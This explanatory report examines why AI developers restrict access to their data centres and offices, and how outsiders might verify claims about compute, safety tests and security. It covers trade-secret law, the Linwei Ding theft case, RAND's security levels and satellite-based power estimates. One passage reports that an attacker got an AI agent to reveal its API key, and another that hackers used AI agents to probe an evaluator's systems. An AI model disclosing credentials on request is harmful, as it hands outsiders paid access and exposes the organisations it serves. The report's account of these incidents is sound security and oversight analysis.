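# Secrecy at AI Development Sites and the Outside Verification of Company Claims

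## What is closed to visitors, and which company claims depend on it?

AI companies work in offices, where researchers and engineers write code and plan experiments, and in data centres, which may be a thousand miles away. In the data centres, racks of specialised chips run the experiments and generate answers to customers' questions. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The industry calls the computing power they supply compute, and measures it in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or arithmetic operations. Training a model takes a lot of compute. A program repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives useful output. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies those files has the model.

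Neither kind of place admits many outsiders. Companies give several reasons, including the need to protect customers' data and intellectual property. That property includes trade secrets, which are valuable information that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The restricted access matters because companies make public claims about what goes on inside, including how much compute they have, how their models did in safety tests, how well they guard the weights, and how fast their research is moving. Verification means checking such a claim against evidence that the company could not easily have shaped or selected, but the company itself holds much of that evidence.

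### From the fence to the server hall

Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. *What's It Like Inside a Data Center?* (Marx, 2026) puts the number at nearly 600 in 2025, about 150 of them "hyperscale", the very large kind that has spread with generative AI. Nobody needs permission to look at them from outside, and Marx watched a Microsoft site from a bench beside a neighbourhood lake.

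Apart from long windowless walls, a passer-by mostly sees the equipment that powers and cools the computers. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* describes electricity substations and either huge water-filled cooling towers or rows of dozens of industrial air conditioners. At one building in northern Virginia, the reporter counted almost 40 diesel generators, which the operator said were for backup and occasional testing. Equipment of this size is hard to hide, and it gives a rough idea of how much computing a building can support.

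Each step further into a site requires more permission. Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* lists six layers of physical security at the company's sites. Signs and fencing mark the property boundary. The second layer has an anti-climb fence, a vehicle barrier, thermal cameras and guards on patrol, and the third is the building entrance, with checkpoints, badges and iris scans. Inside are the security control room, then the server floor, which very few people may enter, and finally a "crusher room" where staff destroy old storage devices so that nobody can recover the data. This is Google's own account, and other operators arrange things differently, but the general order (fence, plant, building, computers) is common.

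The server hall is the room that holds the racks of computers. The best public description of one at a leading AI developer is probably ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, about the machine Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis in 2024. Each rack there held eight servers with eight GPUs each. At that density, 100,000 GPUs fill more than 1,500 racks. In January, Fortune (2026) gave a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. The 64 GPUs in a single rack would then be worth between $1.6 million and $2.6 million, which would give even an operator with no secrets a reason to lock the room.

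In a colocation data centre, many companies rent space under one roof and keep their own servers there, often in locked cages. A television crew visited one in Dallas run by Digital Realty, one of the world's largest operators. According to Scripps News' *Inside the secretive data centers powering the AI boom*, entry required passing through a single-file turnstile, several card swipes and a biometric scan, and touching any cage would have set off a building-wide alarm.

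### Who decides who comes in

Google and the other largest technology companies often build and run their own data centres, where one company decides who may enter. In leased data centres, the landlord and tenant share control. Marx explains that Digital Realty leases entire buildings to some customers, including the major cloud providers, and rents rack space to others. According to the documentation of Equinix, another colocation company, a tenant who wants to restrict entry to the cage around its own computers must ask Equinix to approve the restriction and put it in place. Equinix also has a camera inside the cage, pointed at the door, and keeps the footage.

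Some arrangements involve even more companies. OpenAI's best-known data centre, in Abilene, Texas, is part of its Stargate building programme. According to Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, a firm called Crusoe builds and co-owns the site and leases it to Oracle, which operates it and rents the compute to OpenAI. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* names Crusoe as the operator instead, though "operator" may refer to the computers in one account and the buildings in the other. Oracle owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft, once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, was pursuing its own AI development on the same tract of land.

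Because control of the site is divided, OpenAI may not be free to invite an inspector into a hall full of Oracle's equipment on Crusoe's property. But Oracle presumably knows how much compute it has billed to OpenAI, and Crusoe presumably knows how much power the buildings draw, and neither figure depends on OpenAI's word.

These restrictions also apply to employees. Wong (2020), in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, described her visit as rare for a Google employee, even though she worked with the developers who rely on those machines. The Register reported in *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012) that even the head of information security at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had to ask the vice-president in charge before visiting. A refusal to admit the public is therefore weak evidence that a company has something to hide from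 the public in particular.

### Offices, and the part that is not a place

An AI developer's offices also have an outer and an inner part, though the company usually controls both. Smith (2026), in *I went inside OpenAI’s secretive San Francisco headquarters*, describes a building with no sign or logo. A guard showed him how to scan a code for entry, front-desk staff signed him in, and someone walked him to a seminar room for an off-the-record session. He was not allowed to take photographs. Before the session he could wander fairly freely, and he saw a player piano, a papier-mâché frog and museum-like displays on the history of AI. He describes no research, and the engineers' work that afternoon took place elsewhere in the building or on screens.

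The screens matter more, because a developer's code, training data, experiment results and model weights are stored on internal systems that staff reach over a network. An engineer at a desk in San Francisco can start a training run on chips in Texas, and the record of that run (who started it, on how many chips, for how long, with what result) is a set of files and logs. Two server halls with the same racks and fan noise look alike from the aisle, even when one is training a new model and the other is answering questions from the public. When the ServeTheHome crew asked to see inside a server at Colossus, they could not open one because the machines were busy with training jobs, and they had no way to see what those jobs were.

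So a company can become more closed without changing who can enter its buildings. Karen Hao, a journalist who has followed OpenAI since 2019, told Brodsky in *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'* that outsiders can no longer see into the company's datasets. Brodsky dates the change to early 2019, when OpenAI began to move away from open research and details of its training methods became harder to find.

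### What visitors have met

The Axios reporter asked several companies for a tour of a data centre. Some refused. Others required visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to pass on what they see or hear, before entering the campus, and even then server halls were typically off limits. Digital Realty instead offered a visit to its "innovation lab" in Ashburn, Virginia, which has a working test hall built partly to show to customers, lawmakers and journalists. The reporter could take photographs there, stood on a glass floor above the cooling pipes, and saw a rack of Nvidia equipment that the guide valued at about $1 million. Digital Realty also gave a tour of a nearby campus under construction.

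The reporter concluded that companies can show the public how these facilities work without revealing proprietary information, which seems right within limits. A demonstration hall shows visitors what AI hardware looks like, how loud it is and how it stays cool. This is a large part of what neighbours and local politicians want to know, but no AI developer's claims depend on what the hall shows.

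Getting inside a real site takes longer. Macias (2026), in *It took 3 months to get inside this massive Texas data center*, reported for Fox News on a visit to a site whose developer, one of the biggest in the industry, was arguing that the benefits of data centres reach well beyond the technology inside. Operators choose which reporters to admit and when, and a company that wants to promote its data centres has an obvious reason to let reporters in.

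The Colossus tour shows how much a company can control what is published even when it opens its server hall. ServeTheHome disclosed that Supermicro, which supplied the racks, paid for the piece, and that Musk and his team gave special approval. It also told readers that some things would be blurred and that it would be "intentionally vague" about others. Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* adds that an NDA barred disclosure of the machine's power draw and pump sizes, and that xAI censored parts of the video before release. Viewers could see that the building held a great many GPUs, but the missing power figure would have helped them work out how many could run at once.

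University computing centres share such details more freely, as they have fewer rivals to worry about. Texas Standard's *Data centers are being built across Texas every day* described how the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin cools its servers through the hottest eight hours of the day with water from a million-gallon tank.

Data centre companies differ on whether paying customers may visit. Equinix offers them free tours for up to ten guests at a time, but lets them take photographs only inside their own fully screened space, which it says is partly to protect the anonymity of other customers. AWS does not let customers in, saying that its data centres host many of them and a tour would expose everyone's equipment to a stranger. It refers them instead to a digital tour and to reports by outside auditors. Neither company's explanation mentions intellectual property. Local governments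 can also lack information about a site, since developers may use NDAs and shell companies to keep the details of a deal from the public, as Goldenstein and Foxhall (2026) reported from Texas.

Reporters have had least access to the AI developers' own offices. In 2019 Hao spent three days at OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review*. *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026) calls her one of the first journalists to get inside. Her resulting article, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), found a gap between the values OpenAI professed in public and the way it worked in private, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). This finding is more serious than anything from the data-centre tours, and hardware would not have revealed it because it concerns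 how people behaved.

### Three kinds of claim

Access to a building helps outsiders verify some company claims but not others. The claims fall roughly into physical claims, claims about models and claims about conduct.

**Physical claims** concern chips, power and water. In a 2025 release quoted by Site Selection, OpenAI said that an agreement with Oracle would bring it to more than 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under development, which would run over 2 million chips. The two figures are consistent, since 5 gigawatts across 2 million chips is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, a reasonable allowance for a modern AI chip with its share of networking and cooling. But both figures come from OpenAI, so their consistency proves little, and "under development" covers anything from a running data hall to an empty site under contract.

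Cleanview gives 200 megawatts for the first phase at Abilene, switched on in September 2025, and about 1.2 gigawatts for the whole plan. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated 824 megawatts for the computers as of November 2026. These figures don't contradict each other because they describe different dates and different things, and a physical claim needs to specify both before anyone can check it. It could then be checked against electricity and water meter readings, chip delivery records, and a count of the racks. Outsiders can estimate some of this from a distance, as Epoch AI did with satellite and drone images, public filings and a model of the cooling equipment. A walk through the server hall would help more with physical claims than with any other kind, though a visitor who counts racks still has to trust that they are full and switched on.

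**Model claims** concern what a model can do and how it did in tests. Suppose a developer announces that its new model gave no useful help to testers who posed as amateurs trying to make a biological weapon. To check this, an outsider would need to know which version of the model the testers used and whether customers get the same one. The outsider would also need the questions, the number of attempts, any tools the model had, the scoring rules, and the full transcripts, including those from runs the company left out of its report. Anyone can check claims about everyday ability by putting questions to a model after its release. This works less well for claims about danger, because the released model usually has safeguards that can mask what it can do. Only the developer has most of the records needed to check such claims, though some companies let outside evaluators see part of them, and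 a few have let evaluators work on the inside with nearly the same access as staff.

**Conduct claims** concern what the company and its people do: how they protect the weights, what share of compute goes to safety research, how fast the research is going. On security, for example, AWS states that a request to enter one of its data centres must name the layer the person needs to reach and is valid only for a limited time, that no storage device leaves without being wiped or destroyed, and that it can trace every action by its operators to a named person. Someone watching from outside could learn almost nothing about whether this is true. The evidence is in the access logs, and a checker would want assurance that they are complete and unedited. AWS has outside auditors examine its controls and publishes a summary of the result. This is much better than AWS's word alone, but the public still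 sees only a conclusion and not the logs.

The share of compute that goes to safety is harder to verify, because the checker needs two figures. The first is the total compute the company used, possibly across several suppliers. The suppliers' bills would help here, since the developer does not write them. The second is the compute used for safety, which no bill records. That figure would have to come from the developer's internal job records, and someone would have to decide which jobs count as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions better might make it both safer and more saleable, so a company could file the training run under either heading without lying.

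Claims about the pace of research raise the same difficulty, but it is worse. A company that says AI tools have doubled its speed is comparing its actual progress with the progress it would have made without them. With access to code histories, experiment records and timesheets, an outsider could establish the actual progress. Progress without the tools has to be estimated, and the people best placed to estimate it work for the company.

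## Why do companies cite intellectual property, and does the argument hold?

Intellectual property covers several rights, and a visitor threatens only some of them. Patents are already published, and copyright still protects a book after everyone has read it, so an outsider looking around a building does little harm to either. A trade secret loses its protection once it is no longer secret, so an AI company that cites intellectual property to turn visitors away has most reason to worry about its trade secrets.

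### How the law protects a secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. *§1839. Definitions* (2021), in the United States Code, covers nearly any business, scientific or engineering information, including designs, methods and code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. In 2016 Congress substituted this reference to people who could profit for "the public", so what counts now is how much rivals know.

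Trade secret law prohibits acquiring a secret through improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. It also prohibits using or disclosing a secret without consent after learning it under a duty to protect it. But anyone may take a product apart to see how it works, or arrive at the same idea independently. A secret need not be on paper, and even facts that an employee has memorised may qualify under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California.

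European law is similar. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that a trade secret not be generally known or readily accessible among people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) notes that this wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The Directive does not list reasonable steps, as the law firm Winston & Strawn points out, but a company that cannot show it took any may lose its protection.

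Locked doors, visitor logs and non-disclosure agreements keep people out or quiet, and they also give the company evidence to show a judge that it protected its secrets. According to IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016), the measures need not be "heroic" or "fail-safe", but a defendant can always point to some further step the owner could have taken. Cautious lawyers therefore tend to recommend more security than the law requires, since one more locked door costs little compared with losing a valuable secret in court.

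### The case of Linwei Ding

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how this works in practice. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the measures Google took to protect its secrets. Google had guards on its campus and cameras at most building entrances, and it used badges to restrict certain floors to certain employees. Guests had to register in advance, and staff had to escort them at all times. Google also logged activity on its network, and every employee signed a promise to hold confidential information "in strict confidence".

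Prosecutors did use visitor rules as evidence, but these were rules for admitting guests, and prosecutors presented them as part of what made Google's protection reasonable.

According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files this way over almost a year, starting in May 2022. Meanwhile, he was dealing with a Chinese technology company that wanted him as its chief technology officer, and he then founded another.

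The argument at trial was about 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers attacked Google's security. They told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the content public. (The indictment, by contrast, alleges that Google limited the secrets to staff whose jobs related to them.) Prosecutors answered that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years.

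In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft to benefit a foreign government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that China's government would benefit, but upheld the theft verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

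On 1 September, a US court sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

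Unless the appeal changes the outcome, Google kept its legal protection even though it let in escorted guests and, if the defence was right, allowed a very large workforce to open many of the files. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that the court treated Google's practices as reasonable measures. This is only one case, and another jury might be stricter with a smaller company. Still, it gives little reason to think that a company would lose its trade secrets by admitting a few supervised visitors.

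### What a trained visitor could learn

The table roughly estimates what a visiting engineer who has built AI systems might learn, without a camera, from an hour in a server hall and another among the researchers' desks. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can be sure what every rival knows.

| What the visitor notices | What it might reveal | What rivals probably know already |
|---|---|---|
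| Server hall: chip and server types | The hardware the company relies on | A lot, if a supplier such as Nvidia made it; less if the company designed its own |
| Server hall: number of racks | Roughly how much compute the hall holds | A rough figure, from the size of the power and cooling plant |
| Server hall: cables and network switches | How the company links chips for large training runs | The usual designs, but not every choice the company made |
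| Server hall: pipes, pumps and cooling units | How tightly the company can pack its chips | Much of it, as suppliers sell similar equipment to everyone |
| Engineering area: screens and whiteboards | Code, test results, a method that works | Little |
| Engineering area: names of training runs | That a new model is on the way, perhaps its size or purpose | Little, until the company announces it |
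| Engineering area: staff conversation | Plans, setbacks, ideas that failed | Little, apart from what former staff have brought with them |

The Ding case suggests that much of what is valuable in a data centre can't be seen by walking through it. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three were software designs, and two were specifications for the insides of chips. The other two covered the design, performance and operation of Google's machines and of the larger systems built from them. A trained visitor might learn some of what is in those last two categories by looking, such as how Google arranges the machines in a rack, but not how well they perform.

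Steve Novak, an expert witness for Ding's defence, told the jury that some of the information in the documents would be valuable to competitors but that nobody could use it to copy Google's data-centre technology (Miller, 2026). Prosecutors took a different view of how much work the documents would save. But if experts can disagree about what a rival could do with 105 internal documents, an hour's walk past closed server racks is unlikely to reveal much to a competitor.

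A visitor who spends an hour among the researchers poses a greater risk to a company's intellectual property. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies might protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. From 2012 to 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because algorithms improved. At that rate, a company that learned a year's worth of a rival's improvements could do the same work with about a third of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of these ideas.

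Knowing what doesn't work can be valuable too. If a visitor learns that a team dropped an approach after three months and tells a rival, the rival could save those three months.

### The argument in four premises

Companies rarely set out the intellectual-property argument in full. To justify keeping someone out, it would need all of these premises:

1. The closed area holds valuable secrets.
2. A visitor could carry them away.
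3. The visit would help rivals or weaken the company's legal protection.
4. No measure short of exclusion would be enough.

The claim that companies have valuable secrets is the easiest part of the argument to accept. The Ding jury found that Google's documents contained trade secrets, and even the defence's expert thought some of them would be useful to competitors. It is hard to dispute that engineering areas contain such secrets, but whether a server hall does depends on its equipment. A company that designs its own chips and network cards, as Google does, has more to hide there than one that fills the hall with Nvidia's standard products. As the Colossus tour showed, a company may be willing to film a hall of bought hardware if it can blur a few details.

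Whether a visitor could carry a secret away depends on how much information it contains. Ding took more than 1,000 files because he had an account on the network and nearly a year to use it. A visitor with neither could not memorise a chip specification or a set of model weights, but could remember the number of racks in a row or a one-line idea on a whiteboard. So the premise that visitors could carry secrets away fails for most of what is in a data centre, but holds for some of the most valuable things in the offices.

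The harm from a visit depends on who the visitor is. A journalist might publish what they saw, and an engineer might later join a competitor. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious risk with outside evaluators. Someone who reviews several AI companies may unintentionally carry tacit knowledge (what people learn without writing it down) from one to another. An evaluator who has seen how one developer solved a problem may find it hard to ask another about the same problem without hinting at the solution.

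The claim about legal protection is much weaker. US law prohibits a person who learns a trade secret under a duty of confidence from disclosing or using it without consent. That rule would be unnecessary if sharing a secret in confidence ended its protection. In Europe the test is whether the information is generally known in the relevant circles, and showing it to one inspector who has promised confidentiality does not make it generally known. Admitting visitors without conditions could damage a company's legal case, but a visit under a non-disclosure agreement should not. The law therefore gives a company good reason to attach conditions to entry, but much less reason to refuse it.

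Companies may not need to exclude outside evaluators to protect their intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues list less restrictive safeguards, many of which other industries already use. Evaluators can sign agreements, work under escort, and read documents in a room on the company's site. Companies can give them accounts that expire automatically and show only what the job requires, and can log what they open. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such safeguards can likely reduce the risks to an acceptable level, though they hadn't tested this on an AI company.

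Some AI companies have shared more than their visitor policies suggest. In early 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. It did not require the companies to open their server halls, so it is not direct evidence about them. But information about unreleased models is surely at least as sensitive as the layout of a room, and four competitors decided they could share some of it on conditions.

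Protecting intellectual property is therefore a strong reason to keep casual visitors out of an engineering area, but a fairly weak reason to keep a vetted inspector out of a server hall if the inspector is escorted, has no camera or network access, and is bound by a duty of confidence.

### The companies' reply

A company could answer that this relies too heavily on promises. Non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce because it is hard to prove where an idea came from. If a rival starts using a training method six months after an inspector saw it on a screen, the rival can say that its own researchers thought of it. That would be lawful, and it might be true, since many people are working on the same problems. The company would need emails or copied files to show otherwise, and there would be none if the inspector had simply remembered the idea.

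Even a company that wins its case can't get the knowledge back. A court can award money or order a rival to stop using a method, but the rival's engineers will still know that it works, and the court may have no power over a company abroad.

The Ding case partly supports this. Ding had signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct. When Google caught him uploading a few more files in December 2023, he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's information. According to the US Department of Justice, FBI agents later found more than 1,000 confidential files in one of his accounts. About two and a half years passed between his first indictment and his sentence, a long time in AI.

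This is a serious reply, but it applies even more strongly to employees. An engineer who resigns leaves with years of knowledge, compared with the few hours' worth an inspector picks up. Companies accept the risk from engineers because they cannot build anything without them. They gain much less from inspectors, whose work mostly benefits people outside the company, so even a small risk may not seem worth taking. That is understandable commercially, but it doesn't show that the risk is too large for the public, which has different interests and might well accept it. The reply is also a better reason to choose inspectors carefully than to have none. Someone with a professional reputation to lose and no plans to work for a competitor is a much safer choice than a stranger.

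OpenAI, at least, has restricted its own staff's access to its work. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report on the changes. Under a system called "tenting", only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team. OpenAI reportedly used tenting while developing its o1 model. It also put fingerprint scanners on sensitive labs, cut part of its infrastructure off from outside networks, and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval. Futurism, drawing on the same report, adds that the company strengthened physical security at its data centres.

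These rules made it harder for teams to work together. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though this later eased. A company that only wanted an excuse to keep critics out would be unlikely to slow down its own researchers, so the newspaper's account is decent evidence that OpenAI really worries about its secrets.

But the changes reportedly sped up because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly after training it on ChatGPT's answers. This technique, called distillation, requires access only to the product, so DeepSeek would not have needed to visit the building, and fingerprint scanners would not have stopped it.

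### Other reasons for closed doors

Companies also have reasons for secrecy besides intellectual property, and some of them are better. The most serious is probably the risk of model weights being stolen. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. Irregular, a co-author's security company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them in its summary of the report, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report also set out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations.

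Those levels are still in use, but in July 2026 a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed them weight security levels and added five insight security levels for know-how. It also listed 44 ways to attack that know-how. A company may choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas. The lower insight levels mostly require good ordinary practice. The top two could require isolated buildings with shielding against stray electronic signals, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. An AI developer with these protections could admit few casual visitors. It could still admit inspectors who had passed the same vetting, though finding them might take time.

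The main danger a visitor poses to model weights is physical contact with the equipment. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but someone left alone with a server might attach a device or find an unlocked computer. An escort and a ban on electronics would prevent much of this, but they would not stop an attacker who breaks in over the internet.

Sabotage is another reason to control entry. A saboteur needs only a few unsupervised minutes near the power or the cables to damage a training run. The Information describes two security consultants whom a data-centre operator hired to test its defences. One slipped through a gap in the fence, changed clothes to confuse the guards and left without being caught. The other chatted to smokers outside, followed them in and was stopped by guards. The test supports better fences and alert guards, but it did not cover registered guests with escorts.

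Insiders can do damage without touching the hardware. In a case outside the AI industry, a man received four years in prison for hiding malicious code on his employer's network, which caused hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. OpenAI lists insider threats alongside physical security, suppliers and cyberattacks among the risks its defences must address.

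Uptime is a smaller concern. Customers expect a service to stay on, and a visitor can interrupt it by tripping over a cable. This is a good reason to keep groups small and away from the racks, but it can't explain a refusal to let one careful engineer look down an aisle.

Customer confidentiality is harder to overcome. According to the Ding indictment, Google leases parts of its AI data centres to other companies, which train and run their own models there. An operator can waive its own secrecy but not its customers', so a visit to a shared hall may need the consent of companies that have no stake in the inspection. The problem mostly disappears in a hall that serves only one AI developer.

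Finally, companies may want to avoid criticism. Charnock and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation among the risks of giving evaluators more access, because worrying behaviour by its models could become public. Visits can also lead to bad publicity, as when Karen Hao wrote a critical article about OpenAI after three days in its offices. This harm is real for the company, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, since a public that wants to know about dangerous models would see the same publicity as a benefit. An embarrassing result, such as a failed safety test, would be a trade secret only if rivals could profit from learning about it, and often they could not.

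A company that wants both to protect its intellectual property and to avoid embarrassment will naturally cite the first motive, because it sounds more respectable. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters, but they can ask whether the company would admit a visitor who had no way to help a rival. If it still refuses an inspector who has no ties to competitors and will publish only a conclusion without technical detail, intellectual property is probably not the main reason.

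### How secrets have actually got out

The known cases give little support to the idea that visitors steal company secrets, since none of them began with a visit. Ding was an employee with permission to see the information he took. Google's badge system recorded him in the office on three days in December 2023 when he was in China, because a colleague had scanned his badge. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, notes that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its Claude Code application publicly in March 2026. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek took what it needed from ChatGPT's answers.

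This doesn't prove that visitors are harmless. Companies admit so few of them that one would expect few leaks, and strict rules may have prevented some. A visitor who reads a whiteboard also leaves no trace, whereas the theft of a file may show up in a log. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were worried about people in general, rating human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. Their report singles out employees who let things slip in casual conversation or at conferences. Still, on this evidence, a company would protect its secrets better by limiting what each employee can open, as OpenAI did, than by turning away the occasional inspector.

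Evaluators can also leak information, even if they never visit a company's offices. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that year. METR handles data ranging from published results and work on public models to output from unreleased models and, most sensitive of all, information about how companies design and train their models, when they plan to release them, and what has gone wrong internally. It tightly controls access to the more sensitive material.

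In March, a METR researcher without access to that material was running AI agents on a rented server. The researcher had built an app to run them, largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the app and asked an agent to reveal its API key, a kind of password for using a company's models through software. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use a lot of computing and often produce strange errors. The key worked only for public models, so the attacker got free use of products that anyone could buy.

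The May incident came closer to exposing the companies' secrets. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to advanced models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent staff deceptive messages and used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems. At about the same time, a flaw in a public METR website for viewing test transcripts could have let an outsider reach unpublished results. The database behind the site was supposed to cover only public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive data.

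An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the flaw or obtained anything. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public websites onto systems separate from its internal ones. This account comes from METR, which showed it to several AI companies before publication and reworded it slightly after their comments. An outside security firm checked METR's findings on the March theft.

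AI companies can fairly point to these incidents when evaluators ask for more access. An evaluator that works with four leading developers is an attractive target, and it has far less money for security than any of them. But both attacks came over the internet, and the sensitive data in the May incident was at risk because METR held it on its own systems. If METR's staff had read that material at the developer's office, on the developer's computers, the flawed website could not have exposed it. The developer would also have controlled those computers and could have seen what the evaluators looked at.

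## What can be checked without entering the site?

Some evidence about a data centre is outside its operator's control. Satellite companies can photograph its roof without permission, and many local governments publish building and air permits online even if the applicant doesn't want publicity. Most of this evidence concerns physical claims, such as how much power a site has or whether a building is finished.

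### Measuring a site from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation builds its public database of AI data centres. Its researchers start from news reports, company announcements and sites they already know about. A search for one site sometimes turns up others. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they found buildings belonging to AWS and Microsoft.

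From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most useful, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. If a building has equipment to remove 200 megawatts of heat, its computers probably use somewhat less than 200 megawatts.

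Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to find out how their capacity varies with the number of fans, the width of the fans and the floor space of the unit. With a sharp enough image, a researcher can count the fans and apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers and their network use. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole site divided by IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies that tend to run efficient sites, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

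At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is about 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

That match is close, but Epoch AI has been able to compare its model with a known cooling capacity only twice. In comparisons with other figures, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure, but Epoch AI had already tuned the model on the same data. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

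The method can also produce a badly wrong estimate if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

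Permits help to catch such mistakes. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air permit, which lists the number and capacity of its generators. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can show roughly how much power the site needs, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which can change, whereas a new photograph shows what is there. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, so anyone relying on the original plans would have expected that phase too soon.

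Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. It is probably missing many data centres below about 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute.

### From megawatts to chips

To turn a power estimate into a number of chips, an outsider divides it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling:

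chips = site power ÷ power per chip

For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other IT equipment. A chip rated at 1 kilowatt would use 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, or about 2.4 kilowatts of site power at a peak PUE of 1.4. That is close to the 2.5 kilowatts per chip implied by OpenAI's 2025 figures.

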